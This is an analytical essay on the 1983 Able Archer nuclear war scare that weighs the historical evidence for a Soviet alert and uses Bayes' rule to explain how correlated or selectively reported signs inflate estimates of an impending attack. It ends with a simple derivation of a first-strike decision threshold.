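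NATO had also toned the exercise down. Its supreme commander decided beforehand to reduce the nuclear exchange, and SHAPE's historian found less nuclear play than in previous years. In March, after another NATO exercise, Pentagon officials had asked for more senior players, but the White House kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the chiefs of the armed services out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. How much of this Moscow noticed is unknown, though dummy warheads on a runway are easier to observe than the absence of politicians.

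### Two misleading signs in late October

About two weeks before the exercise, Soviet intelligence had also correctly noticed that American bases had tightened their security and that Washington and London were exchanging more high-level coded messages. The KGB had listed both as things a government might do before a surprise nuclear attack.

The bases were on guard because a suicide bomber had destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut on 23 October. The coded traffic concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony, two days later. Neither event had anything to do with the Soviet Union, and both were in that week's newspapers, so an analyst looking for a harmless explanation could have found one. But the newspaper reports could not prove that Beirut was the only reason for the extra guards or that the coded messages were only about Grenada.

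### How Soviet forces responded

The Soviet military followed Able Archer more closely than earlier exercises. According to Jones and colleagues, the Advisory Board counted more than 36 intelligence flights over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, probably to see whether American warships were moving forward. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the air forces suspended all other flying, which the board thought was probably meant to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

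The most detailed account of the alert comes from Leonard Perroots, the general who headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe at the time. He wrote it in January 1989, as he was retiring from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces it. On 4 November 1983 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported the alert in East Germany. Each fighter-bomber regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it 30 minutes from take-off, ready to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading weapons for war, in a combination they had never carried before.

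A second report, on the 4th Air Army in Poland, arrived on 2 December, three weeks after the exercise. According to the report, Marshal Kutakhov, the chief of the Soviet air forces, had ordered the alert, which involved all the army's units and "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Historians know this line, the most alarming in the American files, only through Perroots's quotation. They have not seen the intercept, so they cannot tell whether the preparations meant fitting warheads to aircraft or something well short of that.

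Viktor Yesin, then an officer at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his and other nuclear forces also went on "combat alert" but never came close to launching. His headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was fairly sure that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, was in the protected command post during the climax of the exercise.

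### Perroots's advice

Perroots read the report about East Germany on the morning of 5 November and discussed it with his commander, General Billy Minter. He said the Soviet activity was unusual and probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the real readiness of their own forces, which he had the authority to do. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was too thin. American bases, including Ramstein, where the two men worked, were then simulating the preparation of combat aircraft. If Minter had ordered a real alert, Soviet observers would have seen the bases go from simulating these preparations to actually arming aircraft.

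The American warning system had given Perroots very little information. Intelligence on Poland came from a source too slow to help him during the exercise, and his warning centre did not receive the most secret intercepts electronically until he fixed this afterwards. The flight ban went unnoticed for a week because of its timing. By his account, it began on a Wednesday evening, the next two days without flying ran into a weekend, and Monday was the Revolution holiday. Overhead photographs did not show fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base until around 9 November. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday because the overlap created an unsolvable warning problem.

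The Advisory Board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots himself wrote that he was uncertain what he would have recommended if he had known then what he learned later. His restraint therefore depended partly on his limited view of the Soviet alert, which in this case led him to the less alarming explanation. If he had seen the report from Poland, he might have recommended a precautionary alert.

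### American estimates in 1984 and the review of 1990

Washington took little notice until the spring of 1984, and then largely because of the British, who had Gordievsky's reports. The British ambassador raised the matter with the State Department, where officials were sceptical. Some Americans suspected that London was using the story to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles.

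In May 1984 the intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, written by their senior officer for the Soviet Union, Fritz Ermarth. It concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. The analysts interpreted the Soviet talk of war as propaganda against the missile deployments, the large Soviet exercises as serving long-term military aims, and the response to Able Archer as a counter-exercise, if "somewhat greater than usual". They also argued that Moscow did not expect an attack, because it had raised the readiness of only selected air units. Ermarth later said that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". A second estimate in August reached the same conclusion. The National Security Archive found that the version for NATO allies left out Able Archer and the Soviet reaction, so the governments that had taken part in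 the exercise did not learn from it that anything unusual had happened.

Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, judged in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead but not overly nervous about an immediate clash. Fear about the future balance is the kind that motivates a preventive attack.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode after Perroots complained, and in 1990 it judged the 1984 estimates overconfident. Its best objection was that the analysts had treated the limited alert as proof that Soviet leaders were calm, without working out what precautions they would expect from frightened leaders. Frightened leaders might also have alerted only their forward aircraft, either because these were the most exposed or because a wider alert would provoke the enemy, so the limited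 alert could not show whether they were afraid. The analysts had also admitted that they had not examined in detail how the Soviets saw recent NATO exercises.

The board wanted estimates to set out several explanations and weigh each by its likelihood and by the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. For 1983 it suggested three: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of an American first strike. An analyst could reasonably have thought propaganda most likely, but wrongly dismissing that explanation would have done little harm. Real fear deserved attention even if it was unlikely, because a president who wrongly dismissed it might stumble into a war.

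This advice is sound whatever Soviet leaders believed. The board's view of what they believed is less certain. It acknowledged that some of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984, much of it from Gordievsky, and it had no access to Soviet or East European archives. It also wrote cautiously about the exercise, saying that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983 and that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

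### What the sources can bear

Historians fall roughly into two camps. Nate Jones and his colleagues at the Archive think the danger was real. Simon Miles, Mark Kramer and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, think Soviet leaders never believed an attack was coming.

The story of a Kremlin panic began with Gordievsky. He said that on 8 or 9 November, he could not remember which, KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent "flash" telegram reporting an alert at American bases. There was no such alert, though tighter security after Beirut may have prompted the report. According to Gordievsky, Moscow thought the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun under cover of the exercise.

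Nobody has found the telegram, but KGB files remain closed, so its absence is weak evidence that it never existed. Miles adds that KGB officers then in Washington do not recall receiving it. Kramer suggests that KGB agents passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread them. That is plausible, given how the stations worked, but it is also a guess. Even if the telegram turned up, it would show what the KGB feared, which is not necessarily what the General Staff or the Politburo feared. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then Ogarkov's first deputy, said that the General Staff would not have told a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy what it was doing.

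The evidence for the military alert does not depend on Gordievsky. Perroots pointed out twice that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert. Miles is right that the story of a Kremlin panic can be traced to one defector and to writers who cited one another, but that criticism does not apply to the American intercepts. The intercepts do not confirm the telegram, however.

Politburo records are the best evidence that Soviet leaders did not panic. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed only domestic business. On 24 November it spent most of its time on the economy. It also decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border, which would be odd if its members had just feared a surprise attack. By contrast, it had held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner.

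The National Security Archive objects that Andropov governed from his hospital bed, where he received ministers and generals, so the important conversations may have left no minutes. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to Andropov and sat on the Politburo, said that the exercise never came up there. These recollections are not conclusive, but they all suggest that there was no crisis, and nobody has produced a witness to one at Andropov's bedside.

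Documents from Moscow's allies also suggest calm. Miles quotes an East German military paper, written with advance knowledge of the script, which notes that the simulated use of nuclear weapons served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect how NATO saw the world. But the paper's title refers to Wintex-Cimex 83, the NATO exercise held in March. Although Miles explains that Warsaw Pact officers treated the two exercises as linked and discussed them together, a paper about a "forthcoming" exercise in March cannot show what anyone thought in November. Other evidence is closer in time. The East German defence minister told his leader in September that Autumn Forge would run as in previous years, and the Czechoslovak report written afterwards gives Able Archer little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported during the exercise that he saw no sign that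 NATO was preparing for war. In 2015, however, he said that the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike. His original report is better evidence of what NATO was doing, and his later claim about Soviet beliefs may have been influenced by the books and films that had appeared in between.

Barrass and Miles put much weight on the Soviet alert ending on 9 November, just as the exercise script turned to nuclear strikes. Commanders who feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, they argue, would hardly have relaxed then. The argument is good, but the end date is uncertain. By the board's dates, the flight ban ran until the 10th, and the title of the American report on the 4th Air Army gives the dates 2–11 November, although these may refer to the exercise. The alert may also have ended on the 9th for another reason. Soviet planners considered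 public holidays a likely moment for an attack, and officers in the missile bunkers were told that the alert was for the 7 November holiday. Commanders worried about the holiday could have relaxed once it had passed.

On 19 November, Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister and a Politburo member, warned in *Pravda* that it was getting harder to tell NATO's exercises from "a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". He mentioned Autumn Forge by name, so at least one Soviet leader was paying attention to it, but the article does not show that he had mistaken it for an attack. He was writing for the public while Moscow was campaigning against the Pershing missiles, and he had good reason to make NATO look reckless.

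A confidential Soviet military journal repeated his point in February 1984, which suggests that it was more than propaganda. The article said that, "according to Western military observers", it had been hard to tell training from preparation for aggression. The Archive suspects that the reference to Westerners was cover for criticizing the Soviet side. It may be right, but when it quoted the sentence again in 2025, it replaced the attribution with an ellipsis, which makes a report of Western opinion look like a Soviet admission.

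The many interviews with Soviet officers can support either camp. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer, but this is weak evidence because Soviet officers usually knew the whole series of exercises as Autumn Forge. He named Autumn Forge and Reforger as NATO's most dangerous exercises, yet said that he had felt no immediate threat of war. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, called the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and recalled night shifts at the office. Andrian Danilevich, a senior nuclear strategist, remembered great tension but no sense of an immediate threat. Miles quotes Yesin as saying that commanders knew NATO was only exercising. In the Archive's longer version, Yesin adds that they could not completely rule out a real strike. The commanders therefore probably thought it was an exercise but took precautions in case they were wrong.

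Miles also draws on an incident from six weeks earlier. On 26 September a new Soviet warning satellite reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided almost at once that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. Miles argues that commanders who expected a surprise attack would have challenged him. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that this incident may be a better test of nuclear stability than Able Archer, which was already familiar to Soviet observers. It shows that the Soviet system could absorb an alarming signal. But the satellites had been working for only a year and Soviet officers had limited faith in them, so they may have doubted the machine rather than American intentions. They might have found it harder to dismiss a warning from human observers who had watched American crews loading real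 bombs.

The American record has meanwhile become harder to consult. In 2021 the State Department published Perroots's memorandum and related papers in its official history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive asked the CIA for the original memorandum, and the agency refused. A federal judge upheld the refusal because the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure", and an appeals court agreed in 2024. The State Department then reissued the volume without the 15 pages containing these papers and did not announce the change. The Archive published its own copies on 14 November 2025.

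The deletion has made the pages famous but is weak evidence about what happened in 1983. The courts were deciding whether the CIA had to release a document, and agencies guard old intercepts whether or not they describe a near-disaster. The pages themselves do not prove either side right. The State Department historians wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted" differently from before, but its reasons remain unclear. They also thought that later writers had conflated the reaction to the exercise with the much broader Soviet talk of war over the new missiles.

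### Three claims about the danger

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. The strongest claim, that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a nuclear strike, has almost no support. No order, minute or participant's account describes leaders considering one, and a preemptive strike required the Politburo's involvement. Even the National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Closed archives could still contain such evidence, but historians have to rely on the records that are open.

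A more modest claim is that some Soviet forces prepared for a real attack. The preparations are well documented in American intercepts, photographs and Soviet officers' own accounts, though these don't establish the full extent of the alert. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA said that no strategic forces other than the air units in Poland and East Germany had adopted an alert posture, which is hard to reconcile with Yesin's account of the missile forces.

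The purpose of the alert is less certain. Miles thinks it was partly meant to remind Washington that the Soviet Union was ready to respond. Yet the Soviets ordered the flight ban secretly and the Americans took a week to notice it, so it worked badly as a reminder. Soviet commanders may still have assumed that the Americans were listening to their radios, and some CIA analysts believed that Moscow meant parts of its activity to be seen. On balance, the alert looks more like a precaution than a display. Soviet commanders could have taken such a precaution without thinking an attack was likely, if they thought it would be disastrous to be caught on the ground.

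The last claim, that an American counter-alert could have led to escalation, is the most serious of the three because it does not depend on what Andropov thought. Soviet aircraft were armed and 30 minutes from take-off. Gordievsky later reported that Moscow's analysts expected an attack to come from a NATO alert phase called State Orange, the phase the exercise was simulating when Minter asked his question. If American crews had begun loading real weapons, Soviet observers would have had a much stronger sign of attack than any radio message. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA otherwise played the episode down, but it conceded that another officer might recommend such an alert and that it "could have serious escalatory consequences".

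Several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone fired. Soviet commanders would have had to see the loading and misread it, leaders in Moscow would have had to agree with them, and both governments would have had to fail to explain themselves in the hours between. A counter-alert might well have led only to a wider Soviet alert and some anxious telephone calls. The claim is plausible, but historians cannot settle it from the archives because the alert never happened.

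### What Reagan took from it

Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November, a week after the exercise, that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been discussing a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan was probably responding to the general state of relations, though the entry is often quoted as his response to Able Archer. He did not mention the exercise in the entry, and his daily intelligence briefings had not mentioned it while it was under way.

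Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, played down the influence of the war scare when an official interviewed him in 1988. He recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that America could not let bother it or pretending to be afraid to intimidate the West. He said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second, and that a conciliatory speech in January 1984 was part of that plan. Reagan's diary fits badly with the dismissive attitude McFarlane described, and it is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. However, the diary does not disprove McFarlane's claim that Reagan had always planned to turn to diplomacy.

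In June 1984 Reagan read a memorandum from CIA director William Casey that listed the unusual Soviet military activity of the preceding months. Jones and colleagues record that he expressed surprise and called the events "really scary". He was still unsure what to make of them, and around this time he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether it was all "huffing and puffing". In his memoirs he wrote that he had come to realise that many Soviet officials saw Americans as people who might strike first. Torigian argues that Reagan's belief in Soviet fear influenced his policy whether or not the scare was real, and led him to conclude that he needed to reassure Moscow. He compares it with Khrushchev's mistaken belief that Soviet nuclear threats had settled the Suez crisis of 1956, from which Khrushchev concluded that threats worked.

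## How partial evidence turns into a belief that an attack is coming

In November 1983 officers on both sides saw a handful of alarming signs, most of which also fitted an exercise. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can be used to calculate how much such signs should change an observer's estimate of the danger. A small example shows how a warning service can collect only true reports and still greatly overestimate the danger.

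### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. A 1 per cent chance of attack is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the rule as

R = P × L

where P is the odds before a new piece of evidence, R is the revised odds, and L is the *likelihood ratio*, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if an attack is being prepared than if it is not. His example is a movement of foreign troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the movement twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double.

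Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence service puts the chance that an attack is coming at 1 per cent. It watches for a sign that appears in 60 per cent of weeks when an attack is coming and 20 per cent of weeks when none is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and seeing the sign moves the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a chance of about 3 per cent. An attack is still unlikely because peaceful weeks are so common that they produce most of the signs. In 100 such weeks, the sign would appear in about 20 peaceful weeks and, on average, in fewer than one week when an attack was coming.

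If the service sees five such signs and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total. The odds become 243 to 99, so it puts the chance of attack at about 71 per cent.

Analysts often disagree about the starting estimate, which has a large effect on the final one. In August 1969 several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* records six senior CIA analysts' estimates of the chance at the end of that month, which ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. A single sign three times as likely to appear if an attack was coming than if it was not would have raised the lowest estimate to 43 per cent and the highest to 94. There was no record of earlier Sino-Soviet wars from which to calculate the right starting figure.

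### Counting one event several times

The 71 per cent figure is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that, whether or not an attack is coming, seeing one sign does not make the others more likely. Signs from an exercise are not independent. Coded messages, cancelled leave, extra guards, staff in bunkers and crews handling warheads tend to appear together because the same plan calls for all of them. If all five signs come from one exercise, they count as one sign, and the chance of attack is about 3 per cent.

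The estimate does not fall back to 1 per cent, because the exercise could still be a cover, as Tahrir 41 was in 1973. The other four signs would appear in either case, so they cannot help to show whether it is one. About three in every hundred such exercises would turn out to be cover for an attack, so an observer who reasons this way will sometimes be surprised.

In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick's rule against this kind of double counting is to count events, not reports. He took it from a CIA trial in 1967 that replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. By 1962 agents and refugees had sent more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. The replay began in January 1962 with odds of ten to one against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles. The trial merged reports of the same event and gave less weight to doubtful sources.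 By mid-September the odds were three to one against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

The people who ran the trial knew how the crisis had ended, so the result may make the method look better than it is. The merging also left them with few separate pieces of evidence, so the final odds depended heavily on the starting odds. In such cases, Zlotnick advises telling policymakers how far the evidence has shifted the odds, which is more trustworthy than the final figure.

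Double counting is common outside intelligence services too. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) ran experiments in which people received signals that partly repeated one another, as news reports do. Many participants treated the repetition as new information, and their beliefs swung too far. An intelligence headquarters is in a similar position when several stations send in the same story from different newspapers.

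### Leaving out the signs that never appeared

A missing sign is also evidence. In the example, a given sign is missing in 40 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and in 80 per cent of cases where it is not, so each absence halves the odds of attack. Suppose the service looked for fifteen signs and found five. Even if all fifteen are independent, the ten absences divide the odds by 1,024, which more than cancels the factor of 243 from the five signs found. The chance of attack is then about 0.24 per cent, lower than before the service looked. Five signs is closer to the average of three in a peaceful week than to the average of nine before an attack.

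| Evidence | Starting odds multiplied by | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1% |
| Five independent signs | 243 | 71% |
| Five signs from one exercise | 3 | 3% |
| Five independent signs, with ten others looked for and absent | 0.24 | 0.24% |

The full record is mildly reassuring, but a leader who hears only about the five hits will think an attack more likely than not, even if no one has lied or exaggerated. RYAN was one-sided in this way because its officers had to pass on alarming facts even when they doubted them.

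Long lists make the problem worse. If each sign appears in 20 per cent of peaceful weeks, an average peaceful week will produce five signs from a list of 25 and about 58 from a list of 292, the length of RYAN's final catalogue. A service that lengthens its list will therefore have more to report even if the rival does nothing new. The share of signs present matters more than the count. If the signs are independent and have the ratios used here, about 39 per cent must be present before the list as a whole is evidence of an attack.

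Absences can also be double counted. If the ten signs are missing for one reason, such as a single order to keep off the radio, they count as one absence. The five independent signs then give a 55 per cent chance of attack.

Experiments suggest that people have trouble taking missing evidence into account. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) tested people who saw only a selected part of the evidence. Some corrected fully for the selection, but many answered as if the unseen part did not exist.

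The CIA had tried something close to a remedy in September 1969, with the six analysts following the Sino-Soviet dispute. Each week they listed the events that had affected their view, including things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged duplicates, such as one analyst's entry for a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions to a war and another's for a war-related contact between Soviet and American officials. The analysts then estimated how probable each event was if an attack was coming and if one was not, and the organisers used these estimates to calculate the chance of war. For five of the six analysts, the calculated chance stayed below their intuitive estimate.

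No attack came, so the lower figures were better. But one month with one outcome is weak evidence for a method, and the sixth analyst's calculated figures were higher than his intuitive ones. Fisk was more impressed by the exercise's written record. It showed, for instance, that one analyst had thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking that month irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign against war.

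Other experiments, however, found that people change their minds too slowly. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave test subjects invented intelligence scenarios, one event at a time. Zlotnick reports that when the subjects' own judgements of the events implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically answered 2 to 1. When the events implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they answered about 6 to 1. This suggests that people are not naturally alarmist. But the subjects saw each event only once, and the researchers held back none of the evidence. People seem to underreact to separate, complete evidence and overreact to evidence that is repeated or selected, and these errors would cancel out only by chance.

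### Concealment as evidence

A rival's secrecy can be evidence of hostile intent, but its weight depends on how often harmless activity is also secret. In a country where openness is normal, officials might hide 90 per cent of hostile programmes but only 10 per cent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and discovering that a programme is hidden raises a 1 per cent suspicion that it is hostile to about 8 per cent. In a country where officials hide nearly everything, they might hide 90 per cent of hostile programmes and 60 per cent of harmless ones. The ratio is then 1.5, and the same discovery raises the suspicion only to about 1.5 per cent.

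An observer can easily judge another country's secrecy by his own country's norms. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argues that decision-makers' experience of their own political system partly determines what they see in others. An official from an open society may feel that nobody hides an innocent project, and so assign secrecy a ratio of 9 when it should be 1.5. An official from a secretive society may overlook concealment that ought to worry him. An analyst also shouldn't count every concealed detail as separate evidence, because a single decision to classify a programme can produce guards, coded traffic and a closed road.

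If hiding raises the odds of hostile intent, openness must lower them. A programme that its owners do not hide has a ratio of one ninth in the open society above, and one quarter in the secretive one. A service that treats secrecy as a sign of attack and publicity as a sign of a cover story has miscalculated, and nothing it could see would reassure it. Grabo describes the opposite temptation, in which analysts with abundant evidence of an attack may become sceptical and ask why an enemy who wanted surprise would be so obvious. An attacker who expects this can prepare openly, so openness is reassuring only to the extent that it is hard to fake. An exercise announced in the newspapers, as Egypt's was, is very easy to fake.

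Concealment also makes the failure to find a sign weaker evidence against an attack. Suppose the rival hides its activity so well that the service spots only a quarter of the signs that occur. The service then finds a given sign in 15 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and 5 per cent of cases where it is not, so finding one still triples the odds of an attack. But failing to find one multiplies the odds by 85/95, which is close to 1. Ten such absences cut the odds to about a third, rather than to less than a thousandth as they did without concealment. Five independent signs and ten absences now give about a 45 per cent chance of attack, compared with 0.24 per cent when the service could see everything.

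This is a good reason to think that a half-hidden preparation can be more alarming than an open one, even to an observer who makes no mistakes. The observer still gives full weight to the signs that leak out, but can no longer be reassured by the missing ones, which may just be hidden. The effect depends heavily on the leaked signs being independent. If all five come from one exercise, the estimate falls back to about 1 per cent.

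### Expectations, signals and noise

Bayes' rule gives no help in choosing the likelihood ratios. Analysts have to judge them, and what they expect affects the judgement.

The classic study is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*. She explained the surprise of December 1941 by distinguishing signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere. Much of the noise was good information about a possible Japanese advance south or into Siberia. Other evidence was scattered across separate agencies, moved slowly through the bureaucracy or stayed locked up for security reasons, and nobody at the centre had put it together.

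Even a direct warning could be misunderstood. On 27 November Washington told General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, who was worried about saboteurs, took it to mean sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that he had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that would have made the meaning clear. Such confusion is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, remarked that the atmosphere before the missile crisis, only three years earlier, was already almost as hard to recall as the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

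Wohlstetter was explaining a missed attack, but the same process can produce a false alarm when officials expect an attack and the noise resembles one. Jervis argues that people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous or when they are confident of their theory. He cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. We can't say which group saw the pictures correctly, but an officer whose daily work is looking for preparations for a nuclear strike is likely to become quicker to see them.

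Jervis thinks this can be reasonable, because no theory explains every fact and a government that revised its view of a rival after each stray report could not keep a consistent policy. He points out that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill was right about Hitler, but his way of handling evidence was not obviously better. Telling analysts to keep an open mind is therefore weak advice.

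A more specific error is to forget that evidence for one theory may fit another equally well. In April 1940 both Britain and Norway detected German warships heading towards the Norwegian coast. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. The ships were on their way to invade Norway, which required the same course for the first part of the voyage. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sighting had a likelihood ratio of about 1 until the two routes diverged. Jervis argues that the British and the Norwegians should have been a little less sure of the breakout, even if they could not be expected to guess the invasion.

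Expectations also lead to a hidden form of double counting. An analyst who already suspects an attack legitimately starts with higher odds, but the same suspicion then makes each new report look more ominous, so he counts it again every time. Zlotnick saw this in judgements about sources. An analyst who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba would find it hard to believe refugees who had seen some, so their reports could not change his mind.

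### Coordinated rivals and obvious good intentions

Governments tend to see other states as more centralised and disciplined than they are. Officials know from daily experience how much of their own government's behaviour comes from bargaining, muddle and disobeyed instructions, but they see only what another government does, so they look for a single plan behind it. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. According to Jervis, each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

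Analysts who think this way underestimate coincidence. Two odd events in one week seem nearly impossible to them unless somebody planned both, so they make the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if no attack is coming, too small. In October 1983 the guards at American bases were a response to events in Beirut, and the coded traffic between Washington and London was due to events in Grenada, but together they looked like preparation for an attack. The Soviets may have been especially prone to this error, since Jervis noted in 1968 that they seemed to believe nothing was accidental. But they are not alone in preferring tidy explanations. A text on analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence warns that analysts often judge an account by whether it forms a coherent story, and that what seems coherent depends on which things they already believe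 go together.

Each side also tends to assume that its own peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis quotes Butterfield's explanation that a government knows it means no harm and forgets that its rival cannot see inside its mind. A few officials do imagine the other view. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, formerly the senior official at the British Foreign Office, answered a colleague's warning about Germany by suggesting that a foreigner reading the British press must picture the empire as "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which nobody could approach without making it scream. Few of his countrymen could believe that they looked like that. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the American estimate of 1984 made a similar mistake. Jones and colleagues quote the board as calling it an "especially grave error" to assume that Kremlin leaders would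 share America's certainty that it was not going to start a world war.

"No attack is coming" covers several hypotheses. The rival may be idle, bluffing, exercising or frightened, and a frightened rival will arm and disperse its forces much as an aggressor would. A government that cannot imagine frightening anyone leaves out that last possibility, so it treats the rival's precautions as far stronger evidence of an attack than they are. Zlotnick works through a related case, in which a great power threatens a small neighbour and moves troops to the border. By that stage the only believable alternative to invasion is heavy pressure short of war, and troop movements are almost as likely under that alternative as under an invasion. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the movements that historians will later call an obvious sign give the analyst almost no help in telling the two apart.

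Jervis suspects that statesmen tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He writes that there "seem to be" more cases of this than of statesmen being lulled by a future aggressor. This is a well-read scholar's impression, and he gives no count to support it.

### Is worst-case reading prudent?

A general might answer that it is safer to assume the worst whatever the probabilities, because he may lose an army if he wrongly expects peace but only some fuel and sleep if he wrongly expects war. Jervis takes this argument seriously. He says that officials who overestimate hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting themselves, because they have to weigh how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is. They may reasonably prefer the risk of a needless arms race to the risk of trusting an enemy.

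But this is an argument for cautious action, and a government can act cautiously without changing its estimate. Suppose that dispersing a fleet causes some disruption but would prevent a hundred times as much harm if an attack came. Dispersal is then worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. An admiral who puts the chance at 3 per cent should give the order, even if he thinks an attack is very unlikely. Grabo's 10 per cent for Pearl Harbor follows the same logic. A precaution that might provoke the rival, such as loading bombers, is justified only by a higher chance of attack.

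Raising the estimate itself does more harm, because each revised figure becomes the starting point for the next. If five signs are worthless, each with a true ratio of 1, and an analyst rounds each up to 2 to be safe, the odds rise 32-fold and a 1 per cent chance of attack becomes 24 per cent on no evidence. Leaders will also use that figure for decisions other than the one the analyst had in mind. Dispersing ships makes sense at 1 or 2 per cent, but a first strike could make sense only above some much higher threshold, which a padded estimate may exceed.

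A better version of the general's objection is that people do not act on small probabilities. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the strategist Thomas Schelling listed among the causes of surprise people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. If leaders ignore an honest estimate of 3 per cent, a warning service may feel that it has to say 70 to get the fleet out of harbour. This might work once or twice before leaders stop believing the estimates.

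A government can deal with Schelling's problem more safely by deciding in advance which precautions a low estimate will trigger, so that nobody has to be sure before acting. Jervis suggests that officials should also state beforehand what evidence would count against their view, and have colleagues who argue for unpopular explanations and preferably believe in them. In 1962 some ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light, probably missiles. He thinks only someone determined to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice. In a war scare, the useful dissenter would be someone equally determined to find the harmless explanation. Jervis admits that such arrangements take up staff time and cause quarrels.

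## When fear leads to a first strike, and how visibility changes the answer

A government might use Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of an enemy attack at 25 per cent. Whether to strike first depends on that estimate and on how much the government would lose by striking when no attack was coming, or by waiting when one was. The *strike threshold* is the probability of enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting.

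### Calculating the threshold

Let C be the cost of striking when no attack was coming, which is mainly the cost of a needless war. Let B be the benefit of striking first when an attack was coming, meaning how much better off the government is than if it had waited and taken the blow. If p is the probability that an attack is coming, striking brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)C compared with waiting. Striking therefore looks better when

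pB > (1 − p)C

and gains and losses balance at the threshold

p* = C / (C + B)

In terms of odds, the government strikes once the odds of an attack are higher than C to B.

Suppose C is 100 and B is 20. The threshold is 100/120, or 83 per cent. This government has little to gain by going first, perhaps because the war would be almost as bad either way, so it waits unless it thinks an attack is very likely. If B is 400, the threshold drops to 100/500, or 20 per cent, and the government may strike even if it believes its rival is probably not about to attack. It need not be more aggressive than the first government, since a needless war would be just as bad for it.

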